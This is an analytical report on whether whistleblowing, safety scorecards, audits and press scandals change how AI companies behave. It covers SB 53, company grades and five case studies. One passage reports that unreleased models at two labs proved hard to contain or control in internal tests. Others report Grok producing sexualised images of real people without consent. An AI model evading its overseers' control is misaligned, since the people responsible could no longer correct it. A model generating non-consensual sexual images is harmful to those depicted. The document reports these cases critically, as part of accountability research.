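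SB 53 also exempts whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the attorney general will publish a yearly summary, but it will include only anonymised and aggregated information. So a whistleblower could prompt an official investigation without customers or recruits learning which company was involved.

### What company policies promise

Workers whom the law doesn't protect have to rely on company policy. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded nine companies and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Google and Meta described theirs in the institute's survey. The other five scored 1 out of 10 or less for the quality of their policies.

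The top four companies have similar average marks, but they differ widely in what a whistleblower could safely do. The table gives each company's mark out of 10 on seven of the institute's 29 features.

| Feature of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Protection for reports to regulators and outside AI safety bodies | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
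| Protection for going to the media as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Anonymous two-way contact with investigators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation for a year afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google has the strongest protection on paper for someone like the contractor who calls a journalist. But the institute gave Google only 2 out of 10 for how easily the people it covers can find the policy, so the policy is unlikely to make them much more willing to speak out.

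All four companies do better at inviting reports than at handling them. None publishes figures on how many reports it receives, how long investigations take or how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation. The institute points out that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual whistleblowing statistics, which suggests that AI companies could too.

Meta told the institute that it was developing a new procedure for employees to report AI risks anonymously. The procedure would cover breaches of the company's safety framework and any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The quoted phrase comes almost word for word from SB 53, which requires large developers to have such a channel. Legal pressure therefore seems a likelier explanation for the change than embarrassment over a low grade.

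### What happened to people who spoke up

Meta has kept enforcing its non-disparagement agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams despite much bad publicity. In June 2026 her lawyer said he was also barred from promoting her memoir, *Careless People*. The US labour board had earlier found some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses unlawful.

OpenAI abandoned its agreements within a week of the first story, but Meta did not. One plausible reason is that OpenAI's contracts threatened the pay of everyone who worked there, while Meta was pursuing one former executive, which didn't directly hurt current staff. Meta may also have thought that a critical book would do it more harm than publicity about its attempt to silence the author.

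The Future of Life Institute lists several other disputes from 2025 and 2026, most of them unresolved or only loosely connected to AI safety:

- **Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI.** The company fired her, an executive, in January 2026 after she had opposed a planned feature for erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as its reason. The order of events doesn't show whether her opposition played any part.
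- **An AI engineer at Google DeepMind.** The engineer, who is of Palestinian heritage, claims that Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies firing him for his opinions.
- **Victoria Woodall, Google UK.** She said Google made her redundant in retaliation for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. Google called it an ordinary restructuring, and a tribunal judge dismissed all three of her claims.
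- **William Huesman, Google Cloud.** He alleged in a November 2025 lawsuit that a supervisor blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct. Google had not responded to a request for comment.
- **Anonymous staff at xAI.** In July 2025 they leaked documents about "Project Skippy", in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train its chatbot, Grok. xAI had made no public response by late 2025.

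None of these people had reported a catastrophic risk from a model, so their experiences are weak evidence of how a company would treat someone who did. But they suggest why an employee might hesitate to speak up. Even a person with a strong case can spend a year or more in dispute with a former employer, and outsiders struggle to tell retaliation from an ordinary dismissal.

The lack of reported retaliation at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral is hard to interpret. There is some evidence of a better climate at Anthropic, which publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, two months after the OpenAI story. At the other three, the lack of reports could equally mean that nobody has dared to complain. An anonymous staff survey would help to distinguish a better climate from fear of complaining. The institute would like at least 70% of a company's staff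 to agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but its evidence sheet contains no such survey from any of the nine companies.

### Staff letters and leaks

Employees can also put pressure on their companies without disclosing anything. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

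The letter was collective pressure rather than whistleblowing, because the signatories were stating what they wanted, not exposing a hidden fact. A company can fire one dissenter much more easily than 1,100, and skilled staff who act together can threaten to leave in numbers that would seriously harm it. Outsiders can also see that many informed people are worried without having to verify secret evidence. But the letter identified no specific broken promise that outsiders could hold a company to, and its request was to the government, so no company had to act on it.

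A report by the news outlet Axios on 24 November 2026 came closer to whistleblowing. It found that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

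Outside raters couldn't have found this out, because the models were unreleased and the tests were private. But the report didn't give outsiders enough detail to check how serious the failures were or whether either company had broken its own safety framework. SB 53 would probably protect a safety employee who took evidence of a model evading control to California's attorney general, but it doesn't cover disclosures to Axios.

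## Do AI companies improve after they are scored?

Unlike leaks and staff letters, the main scorecards cover many of the same companies each time, so anyone can check whether a company's score rises after its first grade. It is much harder to tell whether the grade caused the rise.

Suppose ten companies get scores, and a year later their average has risen by 20 points. If similar companies that nobody scored improved by 15 points over the same year, scoring probably accounts for only about 5 points of the rise:

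effect of scoring ≈ change among scored companies − change among unscored companies

This subtraction works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the scores. A new law or stronger competition might affect the scored companies more, because graders usually pick the largest ones. Graders also have to use the same method both times, or scores may change even if the companies haven't. A company with an unusually bad score will often score higher the next time just because part of the bad score was chance, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

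The subtraction can also understate the effect of scoring. Unscored companies can read the published criteria, and some may improve because they expect to be scored next.

### The transparency index from 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the oldest of the AI scorecards with several years of numerical scores. Its three editions differ in important ways.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | 2025 |
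|---|---|---|---|
| Companies or partnerships scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies for seven, researchers for six |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 developers using the same indicators as in 2023 and the same standard for earning a point on each. The eight developers that had also been scored in 2023 all improved, by an average of 19 points.

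The gains were uneven. AI21 Labs rose by 50 points, Hugging Face and its partners by 32, and Amazon by 29, while the other five rose by about eight points on average. OpenAI gained one point, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool wasn't accurate enough. Hugging Face's gain is hard to interpret because it had different partners and a different model in each edition.

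A bigger problem is that the researchers changed how they collected the information. In 2023 they searched the internet for it. In 2024 they asked each company to write a report covering all 100 indicators, then discussed the scores with the company for several weeks. Companies also chose which of their models to submit, and the researchers could not check whether it was the most important one. Only AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI submitted the model that the researchers had scored in 2023.

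Companies could also refuse to take part, and 14 of the 19 that the researchers approached agreed. Cohere and Inflection, both of which were in the first edition, declined. Inflection had scored well below average in 2023, so its absence probably raised the 2024 average.

Some of the improvement was clearly real, because companies published facts that nobody outside them had known. During the exercise, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added an average of 14.2 points to their scores. These disclosures account for about two-thirds of the 21-point rise, and without them the 2024 average would have been about 44. The rest of the rise could reflect information that the researchers had missed in 2023, a different set of companies, newer models, or disclosures that companies made between the two editions.

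The new disclosures are good evidence that the index had an effect, even without a control group. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, its main model, while the researchers were assessing it. AI21 Labs and Writer also reported the carbon emissions from building their models. The two companies are unlikely to have published all this in the same few months without the index.

But it is less clear that low grades in 2023 embarrassed companies into disclosing more. The six companies that the researchers scored for the first time in 2024 averaged 57.5, a point below the average for the eight they had scored before. If a bad first grade were the main cause, those eight should have been well ahead. Perhaps the newcomers had read the 2023 edition and prepared. They had also volunteered, so they may already have been more open than most companies. The simplest explanation is that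 many companies will disclose more if researchers ask them specific questions and publish the answers. Some companies told the researchers that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were.

Companies also tended to make the easiest disclosures. The share of available points they earned for explaining how their models should behave, which only required describing an existing policy, rose from 23% to 69%. Twelve of the 14 companies described their models' risks, but only five reported a proper evaluation of unintentional harm, and only four reported one of intentional harm. Outside access to training data was the only one of the index's 23 areas where scores fell, from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this drop to legal risk, since training data may contain copyrighted or illegal material.

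Computing power is an exception, because scores in that area rose from 17% to 51% even though disclosing energy and emissions figures might expose a company to legal claims. So the index did get some companies to publish information they had reasons to withhold.

### How much of the fall in 2025 was real?

The average score fell to about 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues concluded that the progress of 2024 had been reversed. That conclusion is probably too strong, because they also revised the indicators substantially. They added questions about how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models, so a company that disclosed exactly as much as before could lose points.

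The set of companies changed too. The 2025 edition scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four averaged about 22. The nine companies that were also in the 2024 edition averaged about 49. The newcomers therefore account for around half of the 17-point fall. The 2025 edition also left out two of the three highest scorers from 2024.

That still leaves a decline among the companies that stayed. Seven of the nine lost points, and only IBM and Writer gained.

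| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mistral | −37 |
| Meta | −29 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| AI21 Labs | −9 |
| Google | −6 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Amazon | −2 |

Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so its lower score may partly reflect less effort. But Anthropic also stopped writing its own report and lost only five points, and Meta lost almost half its score even though it wrote one.

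The clearest case of a company becoming more secretive is AI21 Labs. In 2024 it disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to build its model, and how much carbon this emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures. The revised indicators can't explain this, because the section on computing power had hardly changed. According to Wan and colleagues, other companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. Without a count of these cases, it isn't clear how much of the fall in scores came from companies withholding information and how much from harder questions.

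From 2023 to 2025, the companies that started near the bottom did much better than those that started near the top. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 66, and Amazon's rose by 27 points. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. OpenAI's score fell from 48 to 35.

Low scorers may have felt more pressure to improve, but they also had more room to rise, and regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern. AI21 Labs and Amazon sell mainly to businesses, which may matter more than their starting scores. Two years of published scores did not prevent the decline at Meta and OpenAI.

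### A comparison with companies nobody had audited

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from an older kind of AI, software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers privately warned the three companies in December 2017, then published the results with the companies' names in February 2018.

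Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019), after all three companies had released new versions of their products. The table shows the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 | Days until new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 189 |
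| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 | 190 |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The researchers had not shared their photographs with any company, so the companies could not have tuned their software to those exact images.

This time the researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, about as bad as the audited products had been in 2017. If face analysis had been getting better everywhere, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. The audit therefore probably caused at least part of the improvement at the other three.

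However, the comparison is limited because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have started out even worse and improved a lot. The researchers picked Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit, and Amazon after news that police were using its software, so the two weren't a random sample. IBM released its new version so quickly that it may already have been working on the problem.

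Even if the audit caused the whole improvement, this was a favourable case for public pressure. The companies could fix the fault without giving up a product, and the fix made the product better for paying customers, so G, the gain from leaving the problem alone, was small. Raji and Buolamwini could also check the result by buying access to the software. Outsiders can't check a promise to guard model weights or pause development this way.

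Groups that test chatbots by attacking them could copy this design and improve on it. They could test a set of companies, publish the results for only some of them, and test them all again a few months later. Withholding evidence of a dangerous weakness would raise an ethical problem, but the groups could privately warn the companies whose results they didn't publish. The study would then measure how much publicity adds to a private warning, which is more useful to know.

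### Firms with poor environmental ratings

Research on environmental ratings can compare far more companies. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred firms rated by KLD, an agency that advised investors on which companies were socially responsible. They expected poor ratings to prompt the most improvement, particularly at firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from it.

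KLD once expanded its coverage, giving many firms their first rating. The firms hadn't asked to be rated, and KLD hadn't singled them out for their behaviour, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the rating from whatever else was happening at a firm. The firms with poor ratings later improved more than the others.

Good ratings may lead companies to do worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) summarises a study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s. The researchers expected ratings to encourage better performance, but found that favourable ones led firms to perform worse. If AI companies react the same way, a scorecard could push the lowest-ranked companies to improve while the highest-ranked make less effort. The transparency index shows a similar pattern between 2023 and 2025, although six companies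 are far too few to test the idea.

Ratings can also influence firms through their peers. According to The Society Pages, Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley compared KLD's ratings with official data on toxic pollution at thousands of public companies and found that a firm was more likely to cut its emissions if more of its peers were rated. This is encouraging for watchdogs, which can't grade every company. But if grading one company also changes its ungraded rivals, comparing graded and ungraded companies will miss part of the effect.

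AI companies differ from these firms in ways that could matter. KLD's ratings guided investors in public companies, but several leading AI companies have been privately owned since grading began. Regulators also collect data on toxic emissions, so researchers could measure what firms did as well as what they disclosed. There is no comparable public record of how carefully AI companies test their models.

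### What companies said when an evaluator asked

Another way to find out why a company changed is to ask its employees. Ranking Digital Rights scores large internet and telecoms companies on whether their public policies protect users' privacy and freedom of expression. A 2018 evaluation examined whether these scores had influenced companies, and *From Statistics to Stories* (Kogen, 2024) reports the findings.

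The index covered 22 companies at the time. Fifteen had discussed their preliminary results with Ranking Digital Rights, and 11 agreed to an interview with Kogen. Kogen also interviewed one person from a company outside the index and representatives of 14 civil society groups. Eight of the 12 corporate interviewees said they had changed their public disclosures to match what the index recommended.

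Eight out of 12 may overstate the success rate, because companies that cared about their scores were probably more willing to talk. The interviews confirm a change at no more than eight of the 22 companies in the index, or 36%. Others may have changed without telling Kogen. Kogen concluded that the index had influenced companies, but that it was unclear how much.

Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Impact* gives the same figure of eight out of 12, but adds that representatives of four companies outside the index said it had influenced them or probably would. Kogen interviewed only one person from such a company, so the others may have answered a survey instead.

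The organisation also reports that 17 of the 22 companies made improvements by its third edition and 19 by its fourth, in 2019. But the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, between those two editions, and required many of the companies to revise their privacy policies regardless of their scores.

A few changes are easier to trace to the index. When the African telecoms company MTN published its first transparency report, it cited Ranking Digital Rights as a source of the standards it had followed. Telefónica, a Spanish telecoms company, adopted all three recommendations in its 2019 report card. Neither case proves that the company was afraid of a bad reputation. The index may have given managers who already wanted to be more open a useful list of things to disclose.

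Campaigners seem to have played a smaller part than the theory of reputational pressure would suggest. Seven of the groups Kogen interviewed knew about the index and thought it was relevant to their work, but had barely used its data. Many found it too complicated. Companies were therefore probably responding more to the graders and to how they compared with rivals than to public campaigns based on the scores. AI watchdogs that publish hundreds of pages of evidence may also struggle to get others to use it.

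The improvements also slowed. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) found in its April edition that the biggest technology companies were stagnating on human rights and that some had become less transparent. It was the organisation's first assessment of these companies in three years, so less frequent scoring may have weakened the pressure on them. The companies may equally have already made the easy changes, or stopped caring about their scores.

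### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times. Six companies have been in every edition.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
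| Z.ai | D | F | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Four of the six companies have a better grade than they started with, but they had made most of their progress by the end of 2025. In the latest edition, only Meta's grade rose. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all got lower grades, although OpenAI's score had barely changed.

Some grade changes are hard to explain by anything the companies did. Z.ai went from a D to an F, back to a D and then to a D−. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F. New reviewers, new indicators and small differences near a grade boundary could all cause these changes.

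The index also has no good comparison group, because the institute picks the companies with the most capable models. Mistral comes closest, since it was first graded in 2026, and it came last. That would fit the idea that regular grading helps, but DeepSeek has now been graded three times and finished only one place higher.

Meta's improvement is the most promising. It rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with a safety framework that describes risks in more detail. Meta had also run more internal and external tests, and its rewards for reporting security flaws now covered catastrophic risks. But its score rose only modestly. If the institute rounded down, Meta's D in December 2025 meant a score from 1.0 to just under 1.3, so its rise to 1.32 in July 2026 was at most about a third of a point on a scale that runs to 4.3.

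xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and its score dropped by at least 0.35 points on the same assumption. It had stopped answering the institute's survey, so reviewers had less evidence in its favour. The institute had also added two indicators to the Current Harms domain, one on safety incidents and one on military use. xAI was in a poor position on both, with the scandal over sexual images made with Grok and a promise to supply the military "without ideological constraints".

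Neither change in the method seems large enough to explain the whole drop. Losing a full point in Current Harms, one of six domains, would have lowered xAI's total by only 0.17. Reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and nothing in xAI's procedures that linked a dangerous test result to a decision about release. xAI had evidently not fixed these problems despite three earlier grades.

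Legal requirements may also explain some of the improvements. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Meta may have written a more detailed framework because of its low grade, but its lawyers would have wanted one anyway to prepare for the deadlines.

The July 2026 edition quotes no company saying it changed anything because of its grade. It lists recent progress for six of the nine companies but doesn't trace any of it to recommendations in earlier editions. So the index has nothing yet like MTN's acknowledgement of Ranking Digital Rights. Companies might prefer not to admit that a campaign group influenced them, so their silence isn't strong evidence that the index had no effect.

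In every edition, the institute gives each company a few specific recommendations, such as removing OpenAI's power to override its Safety Advisory Group or adding an independent audit at Google DeepMind. The institute could learn more by publishing how many of these each company adopts by the next edition, excluding any that a new law also requires. It could then ask companies why they adopted them, preferably through an outside evaluator who promises confidentiality, as Ranking Digital Rights did.

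One of the institute's recurring criticisms has led to little change so far. Reviewers complained in earlier editions that safety frameworks rarely state danger thresholds as numbers, and in July 2026 the institute was still asking Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable ones. A numerical threshold would constrain a company more than a better-worded policy, because outsiders could see when one of its models had crossed it.

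## Has bad press changed what AI companies do?

A company's grade can drift up or down over a year for many reasons. A scandal has a date, so it is easier to check what the company did next. Five cases from 2023 to 2026 left enough of a public record to ask the same four questions about each:

- Did the change come after the exposure?
- What reason did the company give?
- What else could explain the change?
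- Did it last?

Exposure can have caused a change at a company only if the change came after the exposure began. Even then, the cause may have been a new law or a plan the company already had. Exposure here begins when a reporter sends the company questions, because from then on the company knows a story may be coming.

### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It had promised three times to report publicly on its models: at the White House in 2023, in a G7 code of conduct that October, and at Seoul in 2024. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the documents were "forthcoming". A week later they still hadn't appeared, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) made the omission public.

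Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and one week after the story. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google called any suggestion it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". On 28 April, Google added 17 pages on specific tests.

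Google said it delayed the card because the release was "experimental", and that a card would follow at the full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool that February, so companies may just have taken about three weeks to write up their tests after a hurried launch. Reporters probably got Google to publish sooner or to publish more. Google would probably have published a card eventually, although the only evidence that it planned to is what it said after reporters had started asking.

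The British lawmakers came much later. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The letter can't have produced the card, which was already four months old. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the signatories wanted Google to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
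- publish safety reports on a fixed timetable
- name its outside testers and say when they did the testing

The letter may have helped with the last of these. The timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* shows that Google had avoided saying whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had been involved. In August Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release. Google also named three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

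Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. Its launch announcement said that the UK institute had received early access. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the model's card as last updated on 18 November, the day of the launch, so the card can't have been late. The introduction to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that the card contains more essential information than earlier ones.

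Google DeepMind's separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) was much more detailed. For example, it reported that the model had solved 11 of 12 older hacking challenges but none of 13 newer ones from start to finish. Its sections on biological and nuclear risks still attribute outside findings only to "third party evaluator(s)". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained that outsiders couldn't check these findings with the people who had made them. In December Google DeepMind (2025) again named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its testers but didn't say which of them had found what.

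In February 2026 Google fell short again when it upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower mode for difficult problems, without publishing safety results at the time. Google said that its safety framework didn't require a new assessment, but that it had run extra tests and would share them, according to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, gave only brief summaries of the tests for severe risks. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation.

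Publicity can't explain all of the later improvements, because legal requirements were also changing. The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Gemini 3 report refers to Google's "systemic risk assessment", a phrase that echoes the EU's AI Act.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI also signed the Seoul commitments, as the signatory list in AGORA shows. In February 2025 it published an eight-page draft of its safety framework and said that an updated version would follow within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the deadline of 10 May had passed without one. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed.

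This was about as clear a broken promise as a watchdog could hope for, because xAI had set the date itself and anyone could see that the document was missing. Yet nothing happened for three months. On 9 July xAI launched Grok 4, again without a model card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. The final framework and the Grok 4 card are both dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline and 42 days after the launch. (TIME was still reporting on 29 August that Grok 4 had no safety report.)

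xAI doesn't seem to have explained the delay. The timing fits the law at least as well as it fits the bad press. The EU's duties began on 2 August, and a few days earlier xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework. The next version is dated 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and in it xAI (2025) states that it complies with that law.

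xAI did publish a framework and has kept it up to date, but the pressure didn't make it a good one. Zach Stein-Perlman called the August version "dreadful" in a post listed on Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page, and that version left out the draft's specific danger thresholds. Critics had complained loudly that xAI had no framework, and xAI could satisfy that complaint by publishing one without accepting any limit on its models.

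### Meta's chatbot rules and Grok's images

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. One passage allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and said it had removed such passages after Reuters asked about them.

This case has the clearest timing of the five, because Meta acted within days of Reuters' questions and before the public knew about the rules. Meta said the passages were errors and inconsistent with its policies. That is hard to believe in full, since Reuters found that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

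Earlier coverage had less effect. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta restricted some of this behaviour, but the written rule stayed in place until Reuters obtained it. A company can't dismiss its own rulebook as an unusual test, the way it can a reporter's conversation with a chatbot.

Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the Reuters story, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies later that month. Meta then said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from Meta and six other companies.

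In January 2026 Meta went further and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, saying this was temporary while it built a new version. It announced the suspension less than two weeks before a trial in New Mexico, where the attorney general had sued it over children's safety in 2023. Meta deleted the passages mainly because of publicity, but the upcoming jury trial probably contributed at least as much as publicity to the suspension.

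The scandal over Grok's images began at the end of December 2025. Users of X, the social network that belongs to xAI, asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, so people could find them without a whistleblower. In May 2025, 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* had already quoted a TechCrunch passage that mentioned a report that Grok would undress women in photos when asked. Whatever xAI did about it didn't prevent the much larger scandal seven months later.

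The second time, the company acted within about two weeks:

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | X limits image requests to Grok's public account to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation, and X says it will stop all users from editing real people into revealing clothes |
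| 26 | The European Commission opens its own investigation |

X said that it had no tolerance for child sexual exploitation or non-consensual nudity. Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. The company's first step cost it nothing and may have sold some subscriptions. It announced the broader block only after two countries had cut off access and regulators had started work, so the change can't be credited to bad press alone.

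The fix was also partial. Reuters had nine reporters test Grok privately with photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person in the picture hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. Meanwhile, Grok's public account was producing far fewer images than before. Busuioc and Lodge's theory that organisations change what their audience can see fits this case better than any of the others.

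### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI much more capable than people does what people intend. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years. Computing power is an AI company's scarcest resource, so keeping the pledge would cost far more than publishing a document.

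The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

When US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, it said it would, but it described the pledge as 20% for "AI safety" and said that this had always included work across the company. OpenAI was partly right, because the original announcement had said that many teams would contribute. But the announcement had said they would contribute to superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than AI safety. AI safety also includes work that OpenAI would have paid for anyway, such as preventing a chatbot from giving out bomb recipes.

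The visible change after the exposure was in how OpenAI described the promise. OpenAI may also have given safety researchers more computing power, but its reply included no figures to show this. The four years run until July 2027, so no one can yet say that OpenAI has missed the deadline.

The pledge has become much cheaper to keep. It covers a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has grown enormously since. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025:

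0.2 × 0.2 GW = 0.04 GW, and 0.04 / 1.9 ≈ 2%

This is rough, because "secured" may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Still, the cost probably better explains why the team was short of chips in 2023 and 2024 than why OpenAI hasn't settled the matter since. A more likely reason is that outsiders can't see how a company divides up its chips, so leaving the question open does the company little harm.

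### Cheap changes and expensive ones

| Case | Did a change follow exposure? | Company's reason | Other explanations | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model card | Yes, a week after the first story | The release was "experimental" | Google's own schedule, later EU and Californian law | Mostly, with a lapse in February 2026 |
| xAI's framework and Grok 4 card | Yes, but more than three months after the first criticism | None found | EU and Californian law | The framework did, but without the draft's thresholds |
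| Meta's chatbot rules | Yes, before the story came out | The passages were errors | Few for the deletion; lawsuits and investigations for later steps | No sign that the passages returned |
| Grok's images | Yes, within about two weeks | No tolerance for abusive images | National blocks and investigations | Mainly where the public could see |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | Only in how OpenAI described it | The pledge covered all safety work | The team had already dissolved | No known change to assess |

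The condition p × L > G predicts that exposure will work best when the company gains little from the practice it has to give up. Comparing different cases is a poor test of this because the companies and the harms differ so much. A better test is to compare a step that requires the company to give up little with one that requires it to give up more in the same case, since the company and the scandal are the same.

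| Case | Cheaper step | More expensive step |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Published a card after 22 days | Gave the UK institute early access to its next major model, eight months later |
| xAI | Published a framework | Dropped the draft's thresholds, which might have constrained its models |
| Meta | Deleted the passages within days | Suspended teenagers' access to AI characters five months later, just before a trial |
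| Grok's images | Put the feature behind a subscription | Announced a block for everyone five days later, after governments had acted |
| OpenAI | Restated the pledge | Hasn't shown that it provided the computing power |

In all five cases, the company took the easier step first and the harder one later, usually as a legal requirement approached, or not at all. None of the five delayed a model because of bad press. xAI could have held back Grok 4 until its framework was ready, and Google could have held back Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks, but both released their models first and published the documents later.

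The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody knows what any of these steps cost, and it is easy to label a step "expensive" after seeing that the company avoided it. Cost is also hard to separate from visibility. OpenAI's computing pledge was both expensive and hard to check, so either could explain why criticism achieved so little.

Two other episodes help a little to separate the effect of visibility from that of how easy a practice is to change. OpenAI's exit agreements were secret but easy to abandon, and the company gave them up within a week of the first story. Grok's images were highly visible, but X didn't announce a full block until governments stepped in. This suggests that ease of change matters more than how visible the practice was to begin with, provided that somebody brings it to light. Two episodes can't establish that, and the image scandal also involved possible crimes, which would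 have attracted officials however easy the fix was.

Changes that take little effort are also easy to undo. Google needed no new policy to leave out the safety results for Deep Think, and it could say that its framework didn't require them. A public commitment to a fixed timetable, which the British lawmakers had asked for, would have made the lapse harder to defend.

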